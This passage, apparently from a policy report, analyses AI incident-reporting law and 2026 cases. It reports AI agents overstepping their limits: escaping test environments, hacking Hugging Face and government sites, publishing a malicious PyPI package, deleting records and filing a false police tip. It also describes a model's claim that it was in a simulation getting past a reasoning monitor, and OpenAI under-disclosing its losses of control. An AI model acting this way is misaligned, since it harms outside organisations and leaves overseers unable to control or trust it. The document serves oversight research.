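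The narrower reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and that behaviour is deceiving the developer. OpenAI could argue that it had asked its models to defeat security controls and switched off the filters that would have stopped them. That argument is somewhat persuasive about what the agents did inside the test environment, but much less so about what they did at Hugging Face.

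Arnold and Llerena considered a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. An agent that can hack on its own is more dangerous, but most improvements in AI also make a model potentially more dangerous. The break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

The agents' conduct matches two parts of the legal definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and escape from the developer's control, but the harm fell short of the scale in the definition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether the same agents could have done catastrophic damage to a hospital network or a power company.

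SB 53 also doesn't define "materially" or specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the baseline is the developer's previous estimate, a company that already considered its model very dangerous could argue that an escape didn't raise its estimate. A company that had underestimated the risk would have more to report.

### The state's position

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their findings, so he did not have the best evidence of deception. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

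That limit makes sense for ordinary incidents. If a thief steals an employee's laptop, the state learns nothing about AI from a report. But here the company's own models carried out the attack, and a law could easily distinguish the two cases.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, raised a broader doubt at the same hearing: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." An absence of incident reports could mean either that nothing reportable had happened or that companies were not reporting incidents. The advocacy group ARI had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators had made this choice knowingly, since a 2025 California State Assembly analysis described the bill as taking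 a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In July, he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September, he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in and that its critics had been wrong. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in defending his original bill, but SB 1047 would at least have required yearly outside audits. Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

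A mandatory report would have added little to what OpenAI published voluntarily on 21 July. Arnold and Llerena point out that state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They would also want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI's answer to the last question would have included the warnings of May and June.

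### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
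- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is broader than California's definition, since serious harm to property can qualify even if the damage is well below a billion dollars. But it depends mostly on harm that has already happened. Article 73, a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, gives companies 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models also varies its deadlines with severity.

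*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says that OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the break-in. It's less clear that OpenAI had to. The Next Web points out that the Article 55 duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the experimental model that did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. A regulator could argue that its involvement was enough for the duties to apply, but would still have to show that the break-in caused one of the listed harms.

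California's law covers internal models better than the EU's does. Its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release, and its incident form includes a question about whether the company was using the model internally. A law that combined this coverage with the EU's lower threshold for harm would be better than either, but it still wouldn't require a report of an escape that caused no harm.

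### The circular condition

California's deception category was supposed to require reports of some events before anyone gets hurt. But a developer has to report such an event only if it shows increased catastrophic risk, and officials often need the report to find out whether it does. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting exists to produce this information, so the law shouldn't make reporting depend on already having it.

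Suppose a company's agents escape from a test once in every 10,000 runs. After the company adopts a new training method, they escape five times in every 10,000. Many people would call that fivefold rise a material increase in risk, but each escape on its own is a minor event that lasts a few minutes and hurts nobody. If the company judges each escape separately, it could decide every time that it has nothing to report, and the state would never learn that the rate had risen.

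After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. Each company knew about its own cases, but only a body that received reports from all of them could have recognised a common problem early.

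Without some test of seriousness, companies would have to report every trivial deception. A cautious company could interpret the condition broadly and report any incident that suggests greater risk. But Snow's statement gives companies that prefer not to report a useful precedent. If a swarm of agents can break into another company without meeting the threshold, a lawyer can fairly easily argue that a smaller escape doesn't meet it either.

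### The incentive to assess less

Some reporting duties apply only after a company assesses a risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company can avoid an awkward report by skipping the assessment or doing it badly, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for assessments.

SB 53 partly deters developers from avoiding safety assessments. It requires them to summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, which on its own would give them a reason to make none. But a developer that assessed nothing would probably violate its own framework, and SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. A developer that asked a few easy questions instead of many hard ones might still comply and have fewer bad results to report.

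The deadline for reporting incidents creates a similar temptation. It runs from when the company discovers the event, so a company with better monitoring will discover more incidents and have more legal duties. Arnold and Llerena don't name a company that has avoided an assessment for this reason, and developers have their own strong reasons to know what their models can do. The incentive probably matters most for borderline questions, where nobody would notice that a company had chosen not to look.

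They suggest setting minimum standards for assessments and requiring reports at regular intervals, which would also give companies less reason to rush an assessment before a release. Under such rules, OpenAI would have had to report on its hacking tests on a fixed date even if its staff had seen nothing alarming.

### The attorney general's investigation

California learned more through the general powers of its attorney general than through the reporting duty. In September 2026, Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in. At the end of that month, he served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had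 interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

According to the complaint in Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean a successful attack, and no court has tested these figures. But they are the best available indication of how much a narrow reporting duty leaves out.

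OpenAI's monitors caught the escape on 20 September within minutes, but the complaint alleges that the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI says a person began reviewing the case within about 20 minutes. Both accounts could be true, because the run could have continued after the review began.

California is making two claims against OpenAI, neither directly under SB 53. The first, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance. The second is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In it, the state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every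 violation. With two named defendants and 80 violations, that would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. An order to change its testing or give up profits could cost OpenAI far more.

The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to share information, CBS News reported. No court had ruled on the claims by early December. Such investigations are slow and begin after the damage, so they can't replace early reports. But investigators can subpoena internal records that a company would not volunteer.

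### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, all of which bear on the break-in.

| Recommendation | Relevance to the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials could have heard about the agents' behaviour in May or June |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Nobody could argue that the hacking test was exempt |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response |
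| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified its agents |
| Specify which data developers must keep | SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep agents' logs |
| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI's own count of escapes became part of a lawsuit against it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Anthropic and Meta had similar problems |

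Extending the law to near misses would probably have made the most difference. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident. The next table shows when a report would have been due if the law had covered near misses and the deadline had started when OpenAI's staff first saw each event.

| What staff saw | Due under a 15-day deadline | Due under a 48-hour deadline |
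|---|---|---|
| Agents on the message board and the internet, about 26 May | 10 June | 28 May |
| Security alert, 27 June | 12 July | 29 June |
| Takeover of the package service, 5 July | 20 July | 7 July |
| Evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the attack, 20 July | 4 August | 22 July |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. If the definition had included near misses, the state would have received a report a month before the break-in began on 11 July, even under the present 15-day deadline. Shortening the deadline to 48 hours without adding near misses would have meant a report on 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public. A 48-hour deadline would have helped most with the takeover of the package service, because a report would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its tests.

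This assumes that OpenAI's staff would have recognised each event as a near miss, which is doubtful given how they read the warnings. A law could reduce the problem by listing specific triggers that staff can recognise without predicting a catastrophe, such as an agent gaining internet access without permission or taking administrator control of a system.

OpenAI's own request of August 2026 is narrower. It asked California to require monitoring for models that get past an outside organisation's defences and expose its private data, according to Engadget. Such monitoring might have caught the agents as they attacked Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the message board that staff saw in May, which was inside OpenAI. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections to stop models from getting round internal security controls. Neither measure would require developers to tell the state about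 an incident, so the proposal would also need a reporting duty.

The state's recommendations of November 2026, which California's Government Operations Agency prepared with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, go further, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Licensed auditors would test models throughout development and give the state their unredacted findings. State officials might also assign auditors to companies. That would help because, as METR's Rif Saurous told legislators in October, auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

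The state would also gain the power to shut down a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control. A shutdown order based on OpenAI's announcement of the incident would have come too late, because OpenAI had begun stopping its tests two days earlier, on 19 July. Officials could have used the power in time only if someone had told them about the earlier warnings.

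None of these recommendations is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Volume, cost, secrecy and self-incrimination

A duty to report near misses could produce more reports than officials can read. If ten developers each reported 80 escapes a year, and each report took 20 hours to investigate, the work would take 16,000 hours, or about nine full-time staff, which California could afford. But if companies had to report every time an agent cheated on a task, the total might be thousands of times higher. A large number of vague reports can also be of little use, as with Amazon's million reports of suspected child-abuse material.

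Legislators would also have to define what counts as a single incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. Sidhu and colleagues list this definition among the field's unsolved problems, along with how to distinguish a near miss from harm. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A law that relied only on automated alerts would therefore miss many incidents.

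Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden of reporting by having companies send short reports about a wide range of incidents and detailed ones about the worst. When a fast report would distract staff from containing an attack, the company could send a simple notice first and explain later. The 48-hour deadline looks much more reasonable if a simple notice can meet it, because OpenAI needed more than a month after the break-in to publish a full technical account.

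Confidentiality is harder to settle because detailed reports could expose trade secrets or help other attackers. SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of public records. It lets the state share them with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but includes no similar permission for summaries of risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena think some state laws restrict sharing too much, since the federal government is often better placed to deal with a national-security threat. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did. Publishing them in full would probably reveal working attack methods, but investigators and affected companies could see them in confidence.

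Developers can also share warnings among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have voluntarily agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the agreement's use unclear. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, listed loss of control among the risks that call for timely notification. The companies therefore accept the principle of sharing warnings, at least while participation is voluntary.

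The most serious objection is that a company may be reporting evidence against itself. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 losses of control, and Bonta cited the number when he announced the lawsuit, which lawyers at other developers will have noticed. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI would test similar arrangements first.

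Broad immunity would be a mistake because a careless company could escape the consequences of its negligence by reporting it. Legislators could instead bar the state from using a prompt, honest report as evidence when seeking fines. The state could still use logs and witnesses, and victims such as Hugging Face could still sue. A company that hid an incident would get no protection, so company lawyers would have a reason to recommend reporting early.

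## Checking reported safety against what happened

A company can report only the incidents it has found, however broad its reporting duty is. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed more incidents, several of them months old. Outsiders can use these cases to check how complete the companies' earlier accounts were and how well their tests had predicted what their models would do.

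### Anthropic's repeated searches

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day they had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which means breaking into a machine to retrieve hidden information. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the exercises. It broke into the systems of three real organisations.

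In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

The first search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents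 and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is less reassuring than the size of the search suggests. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted that claim.

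The result also depends on what counts as severe. On 28 September Anthropic discovered that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July. The model was in a routine test that required it to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms. The incident involved no break-in, so even a perfect search for break-ins would have missed it. Anthropic's October report on such "unintended" actions also covered incidents involving several US government agencies, including the White House. The State Department said an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police*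 (2026), which relays a BBC report.

Reviewing the same transcripts again can change the explanation as well as the count. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that its targets were simulated. Researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its July post gave too much weight to what the model said it believed. The later assessment also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post did not mention.

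OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' behaviour in the autumn. The review found, for example, that agents had used developer credentials they came across online to get data from the Census Bureau, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. The data were public, but OpenAI had not intended the agents to get them this way.

But OpenAI did not announce everything it knew. A swarm of its agents took over a German wiki in the spring, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). An incident may therefore be missing from a company's public list because the company did not find it or because it did not disclose it, and readers can't tell which from the list.

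### How long discovery and disclosure took

The dates in this table come from the companies, press reports and *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), an audit of 22 incidents. The disclosure delay here is the time from the developer's discovery to the public announcement.

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Affected party told | Public | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
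|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | August | Date not given | September | About 7 months | About 1 month |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Google: three intrusions by Gemini | May | Not given | Not given | August or September | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Not given | Not given | Early September | Unknown | Weeks, according to staff |
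| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54 days | 44 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Meta: intrusion by Muse Spark | July | Not given | Not given | August | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 11 days |

The Google row is uncertain because Bouke dates the disclosure to August, while press reports put it in mid-September. The Google and Meta incidents, like Anthropic's four, happened in exercises run with Irregular, so one supplier was involved in six of the audit's 22 incidents. These six were spread across three developers, and each developer could see only its own.

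In the Medicare case, an OpenAI model in training got into an Australian government statistics portal while researching public medicine data, and opened public and non-public files. Officials said the portal holds collected statistics and no individual medical information, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible. The public learned of it two weeks later.

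Philadelphia's police department had reason to call the delay over the false tip "unacceptable", but the two cases call for different remedies. A rule that gave developers 48 hours to notify anyone affected would have brought the Australian warning forward by 28 days. It would have brought the Philadelphia warning forward by only a week, because Anthropic was unaware of the incident for 72 of the 81 days, a period that only better monitoring could have shortened.

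Bouke gives the month of both the event and the disclosure for 19 of the 22 incidents, and the median gap between them is three months. The longest gap is 11 months, for an internal test in October 2025 in which an agent uploaded files to the web so it could cite them.

The true typical delay is probably longer. Bouke's audit ended on 26 September 2026, so it could include a July incident only if the developer had disclosed that incident within about two months. For the same reason, a company that calculates its average detection delay from recent incidents will underestimate the delay, and should recalculate it a year later.

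### What the people affected had noticed

Hugging Face detected its own break-in, and its records helped OpenAI identify the agents. But Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations in its July report before publishing, and neither had detected the activity.

Sometimes an organisation's defences worked without alerting anyone to what they had stopped. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's malicious package automatically. The Philadelphia tip went into a spam filter and never reached an investigator, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026). Police had the tip for more than two months before they learned from Anthropic that an AI had written it. Records like these are most useful once someone knows what to look for, which is a good reason to make agents identify themselves when they visit a website.

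Affected organisations can also check a developer's claim that an incident did no harm. After outside researchers found an apparent attempt by an OpenAI agent to hack a Department of Education website, the department reviewed its own systems and found no impact. For the Securities and Exchange Commission, Outlook India attributes the finding of no compromise to OpenAI. The department's finding is better evidence because the department can see its own servers, while OpenAI can see only what its agents did. It is still imperfect evidence, since organisations don't like to admit breaches.

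### Traces on public websites

Agents that use the open internet leave traces that neither the developer nor the victim controls. Fortune (2026) reported that in early September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found messages that agents had posted on the German wiki, and that researchers found more affected sites within days. According to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), a reprint from Reuters, six independent investigations found more than ten previously undisclosed websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised communication, though this activity did not amount to hacking.

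In Transluce's *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied a web security service that scans pages on request. An agent with restricted internet access could ask the service to open a page and then read the result. The researchers identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, dating from November 2025 to September 2026. They are fairly confident about the activity from 6 March 2026 onwards, which began at least two months before any of the agent incidents already reported at OpenAI.

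They also found three attempts to hack providers of public data. In late May, agents looking for a photograph in the University of New Mexico's digital library sent seven probes for security weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed. Two days later, agents sent 12 requests containing attempted exploits to Data USA, a source of education statistics. In June, agents ran into anti-bot measures at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and got around them by downloading a public file from a test server. None of these tasks was about cybersecurity, so a developer that monitored only its hacking tests would have missed all three attempts.

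A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), added data from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. It describes failed hacking attempts against the Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, and aggressive but less serious probing of many other government sites. The researchers found no case in these data of agents obtaining non-public information.

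These records cover only agents that went through particular websites, so an agent with its own internet connection could have done the same things without appearing in them. They also rarely show who was running the agent, so not every suspicious scan should be counted against OpenAI. Cable and colleagues link some, but not all, of the activity to swarms that others had already attributed to OpenAI. In October, volunteers working with Transluce found models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families trying to get round registration and bot checks during public benchmark tests, according to Transluce's *Incident Investigations*.

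### What an incident registry can and cannot show

Researchers have also begun to collect public reports of agent failures. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, press reports, court records and academic papers. They found 602 candidate entries and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record has a link to a source, a supporting quotation and labels for what the agent did and whether anybody suffered a real consequence.

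Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 (24 percent) involved real harm. That share depends mostly on who sends in reports, so it does not mean that one agent failure in four hurts somebody. Across the whole registry, 285 records are security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and only 5 of those involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved real harm. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share with real harm would fall even if agents had become no safer. Excluding records from the ten websites that supplied the most raises the share among agent records from 24 to 40 percent.

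Real harm appears in 54 percent of the registry's records for fully autonomous systems and 8 percent of those for assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to autonomy, because the two groups of records became public in different ways and nobody knows how many systems of each type were in use.

The registry is better for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Every one of those cases involves an attacker, but the registry includes 92 safety failures that happened without one. A developer whose agents got a perfect score on InjecAgent still wouldn't know whether they would delete a database when no attacker was involved.

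Like METR's list of 44 incidents, the registry can't show how often agents misbehave. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) makes the same point about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Kumar and colleagues say the duplicates in their data can't show how many events nobody found. But under stricter conditions, the overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of that number.

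### Estimating incidents that nobody has listed

Wildlife biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in the next catch have marks. The same reasoning works for two lists of incidents. Suppose that for the same year, a company lists 40 incidents, outside researchers list 25, and 10 are on both lists.

The company has found 10 of the outsiders' 25 incidents, or 40 percent. If it finds all incidents at about that rate, its own 40 must be about 40 percent of the total, so there were about 100. This simple method tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use a corrected version named after Douglas Chapman:

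(40 + 1) × (25 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 = 41 × 26 / 11 − 1 ≈ 96

The company's list would then hold about 42 percent of all incidents. The two lists together contain 55 different incidents, so about 41 would be on neither, for a total of about 96. Chance alone makes this total quite uncertain, with an approximate 95 percent interval from 60 to 130.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes independence, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails because some incidents are easier to notice than others. Both the company's security team and outside researchers will probably notice an attack that takes a website offline, but both may miss an agent that quietly reads a file it shouldn't. Conspicuous incidents increase the overlap between the lists, so the company's search looks more thorough than it was and the estimated total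 is too low.

The error can be very large. Suppose there were really 380 incidents, 16 of them conspicuous and 364 quiet. The company and the outsiders each independently find three quarters of the conspicuous ones. The company finds one in 13 of the quiet ones, and the outsiders find one in 28.

| | Real number | On the company's list | On the outsiders' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
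| Quiet | 364 | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Total | 380 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The totals are the same as before, so the Chapman estimate is still 96, but the company's list now contains only 11 percent of the incidents. An analyst who knew which incidents were conspicuous could estimate each group separately, but the estimate for the quiet incidents would be very rough because only one of them is on both lists.

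Other problems make the estimate too high. If another company's agents caused five of the outsiders' 25 incidents, the correct calculation would be 41 × 21 / 11 − 1, or about 77. The estimate is also too high when the developer and the outsiders look in different places, because their lists then overlap less. Outsiders can't see an agent that attacks its own developer's servers, and a developer that keeps few logs may miss what its agents did on public websites.

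The two sides also need to count incidents the same way. One may treat a swarm's visits to ten websites as a single incident while the other counts ten. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that no standards exist for AI incidents and argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until they do. The outsiders should also finish their list before they see the company's. If they add incidents after reading about them in the company's disclosures, or the company adds incidents after a journalist calls, as happened with the German wiki, the overlap is a poor measure of how well either side searches.

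The Chapman estimate is best used as a warning of missed incidents. If two separately made lists of incidents have little in common, both are probably missing many. If they overlap heavily, the company may have found nearly every incident, or both lists may include only the incidents that were easy to see.

### Predictions made before release

Developers test models before release partly to predict how the models will behave afterwards. Anthropic's audits of its models did not predict the break-ins. Anthropic says the audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and none of its tests had put a model in a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and no permitted way to succeed.

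Anthropic has since built such a test, a scenario based on part of the Hugging Face attack, and tasks that a model can't finish without breaking out of its test environment. In the recreated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this apparent improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

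Neither percentage predicts how often a model will do harm in use, because the test recreates a situation that rarely occurs. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Predicting that rate requires knowing how often a model gets into such a situation and what it does there. Suppose, hypothetically, that one run in 10,000 has an accidental internet connection and no permitted solution. A model that does harm in 80 percent of those runs would do harm 8 times per 100,000 runs overall, and a model that does harm in 30 percent would do so 3 times. Fixing the internet connections would prevent more harm than lowering the model's rate from 80 to 30 percent, but only until someone made a new mistake.

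Short tests can also give misleadingly low predictions for long tasks. Bouke models an agent that keeps trying until it finishes, stops or does something outside its permitted limits. In one of his examples, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of crossing the limits. If e is the chance of crossing the limits on each attempt, h is the chance that the run ends on that attempt for any reason, and K is the number of attempts allowed, the chance of crossing the limits at some point is

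(e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

With e at 0.01 and h at 0.02, this comes to 9 percent for 10 attempts and 43 percent for 100 attempts by the same agent. Anthropic's harmful runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so a developer that tested the same model for an hour would have measured something rather different.

A fair check would start with a written prediction. Before release, the developer could have the new model write the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations, and record the share of bad replies as its prediction. After release, it would apply the same definition and grader to a random sample of real replies. Suppose it predicted 2 bad replies in 10,000 and later found 150 in a sample of 500,000, which is 3 in 10,000. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate would be about 2.5 to 3.5 in 10,000, so the prediction was too low. The developer could then look for the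 types of conversation where the prediction failed.

Anthropic has published one comparison of an earlier judgement with later evidence. Its February 2026 Risk Report described the risk from its models as very low. The company later found that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off in 133 million conversations with contractors who were rating its models, and raised the February assessment to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The original report had not considered these rating platforms. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real risk, but says it makes other unknown problems more likely. Correcting an old report in public is admirable and apparently rare. But without numbers behind "very low" and "low", nobody can work out how wrong the first assessment was, or whether the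 company's judgements are improving.

### What zero failures in a test can prove

A developer may report that a model never did something dangerous in 1,000 test runs. The rule of three shows how little this proves about rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

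(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. If a hypothetical company then made a million runs, a rate at that bound would produce about 3,000 failures. The real number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Anthropic's figures give a rate of one harmful run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would find no harmful runs about 96 percent of the time, and the company would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. These estimates treat all the runs in Anthropic's review as equally risky, which they weren't, so they only indicate the scale.

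The rule also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 runs are ten scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 percent to about 26 percent. More runs of the same tests would not have covered a kind of exercise that Anthropic had never thought to test. Developers can do better by looking for the situations where failure is most likely, as Anthropic did after the break-ins, and estimating how often those situations arise.

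### Publishing an incident count that people can interpret

Better monitoring usually raises a company's incident count as well as its alert count. In this invented example, agents become twice as safe while the number of reported incidents more than quadruples.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 3 million |
| Monitoring coverage | 40% | 80% |
| Share of incidents recognised in monitored runs | 50% | 75% |
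| Incidents found | 20 | 90 |
| Estimated real incidents | 20 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 100 | 90 / (0.8 × 0.75) = 150 |
| Estimated rate per million runs | 100 | 50 |

If the company published every row, its critics could see that the rate had probably halved and could dispute whether the coverage figures were believable. Waymo can make a similar argument about its crashes because it publishes its mileage. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it widened its monitoring of internal agents after the break-ins to cover most of their use. That may well raise its incident count, but "most" is too vague for outsiders to correct for the change.

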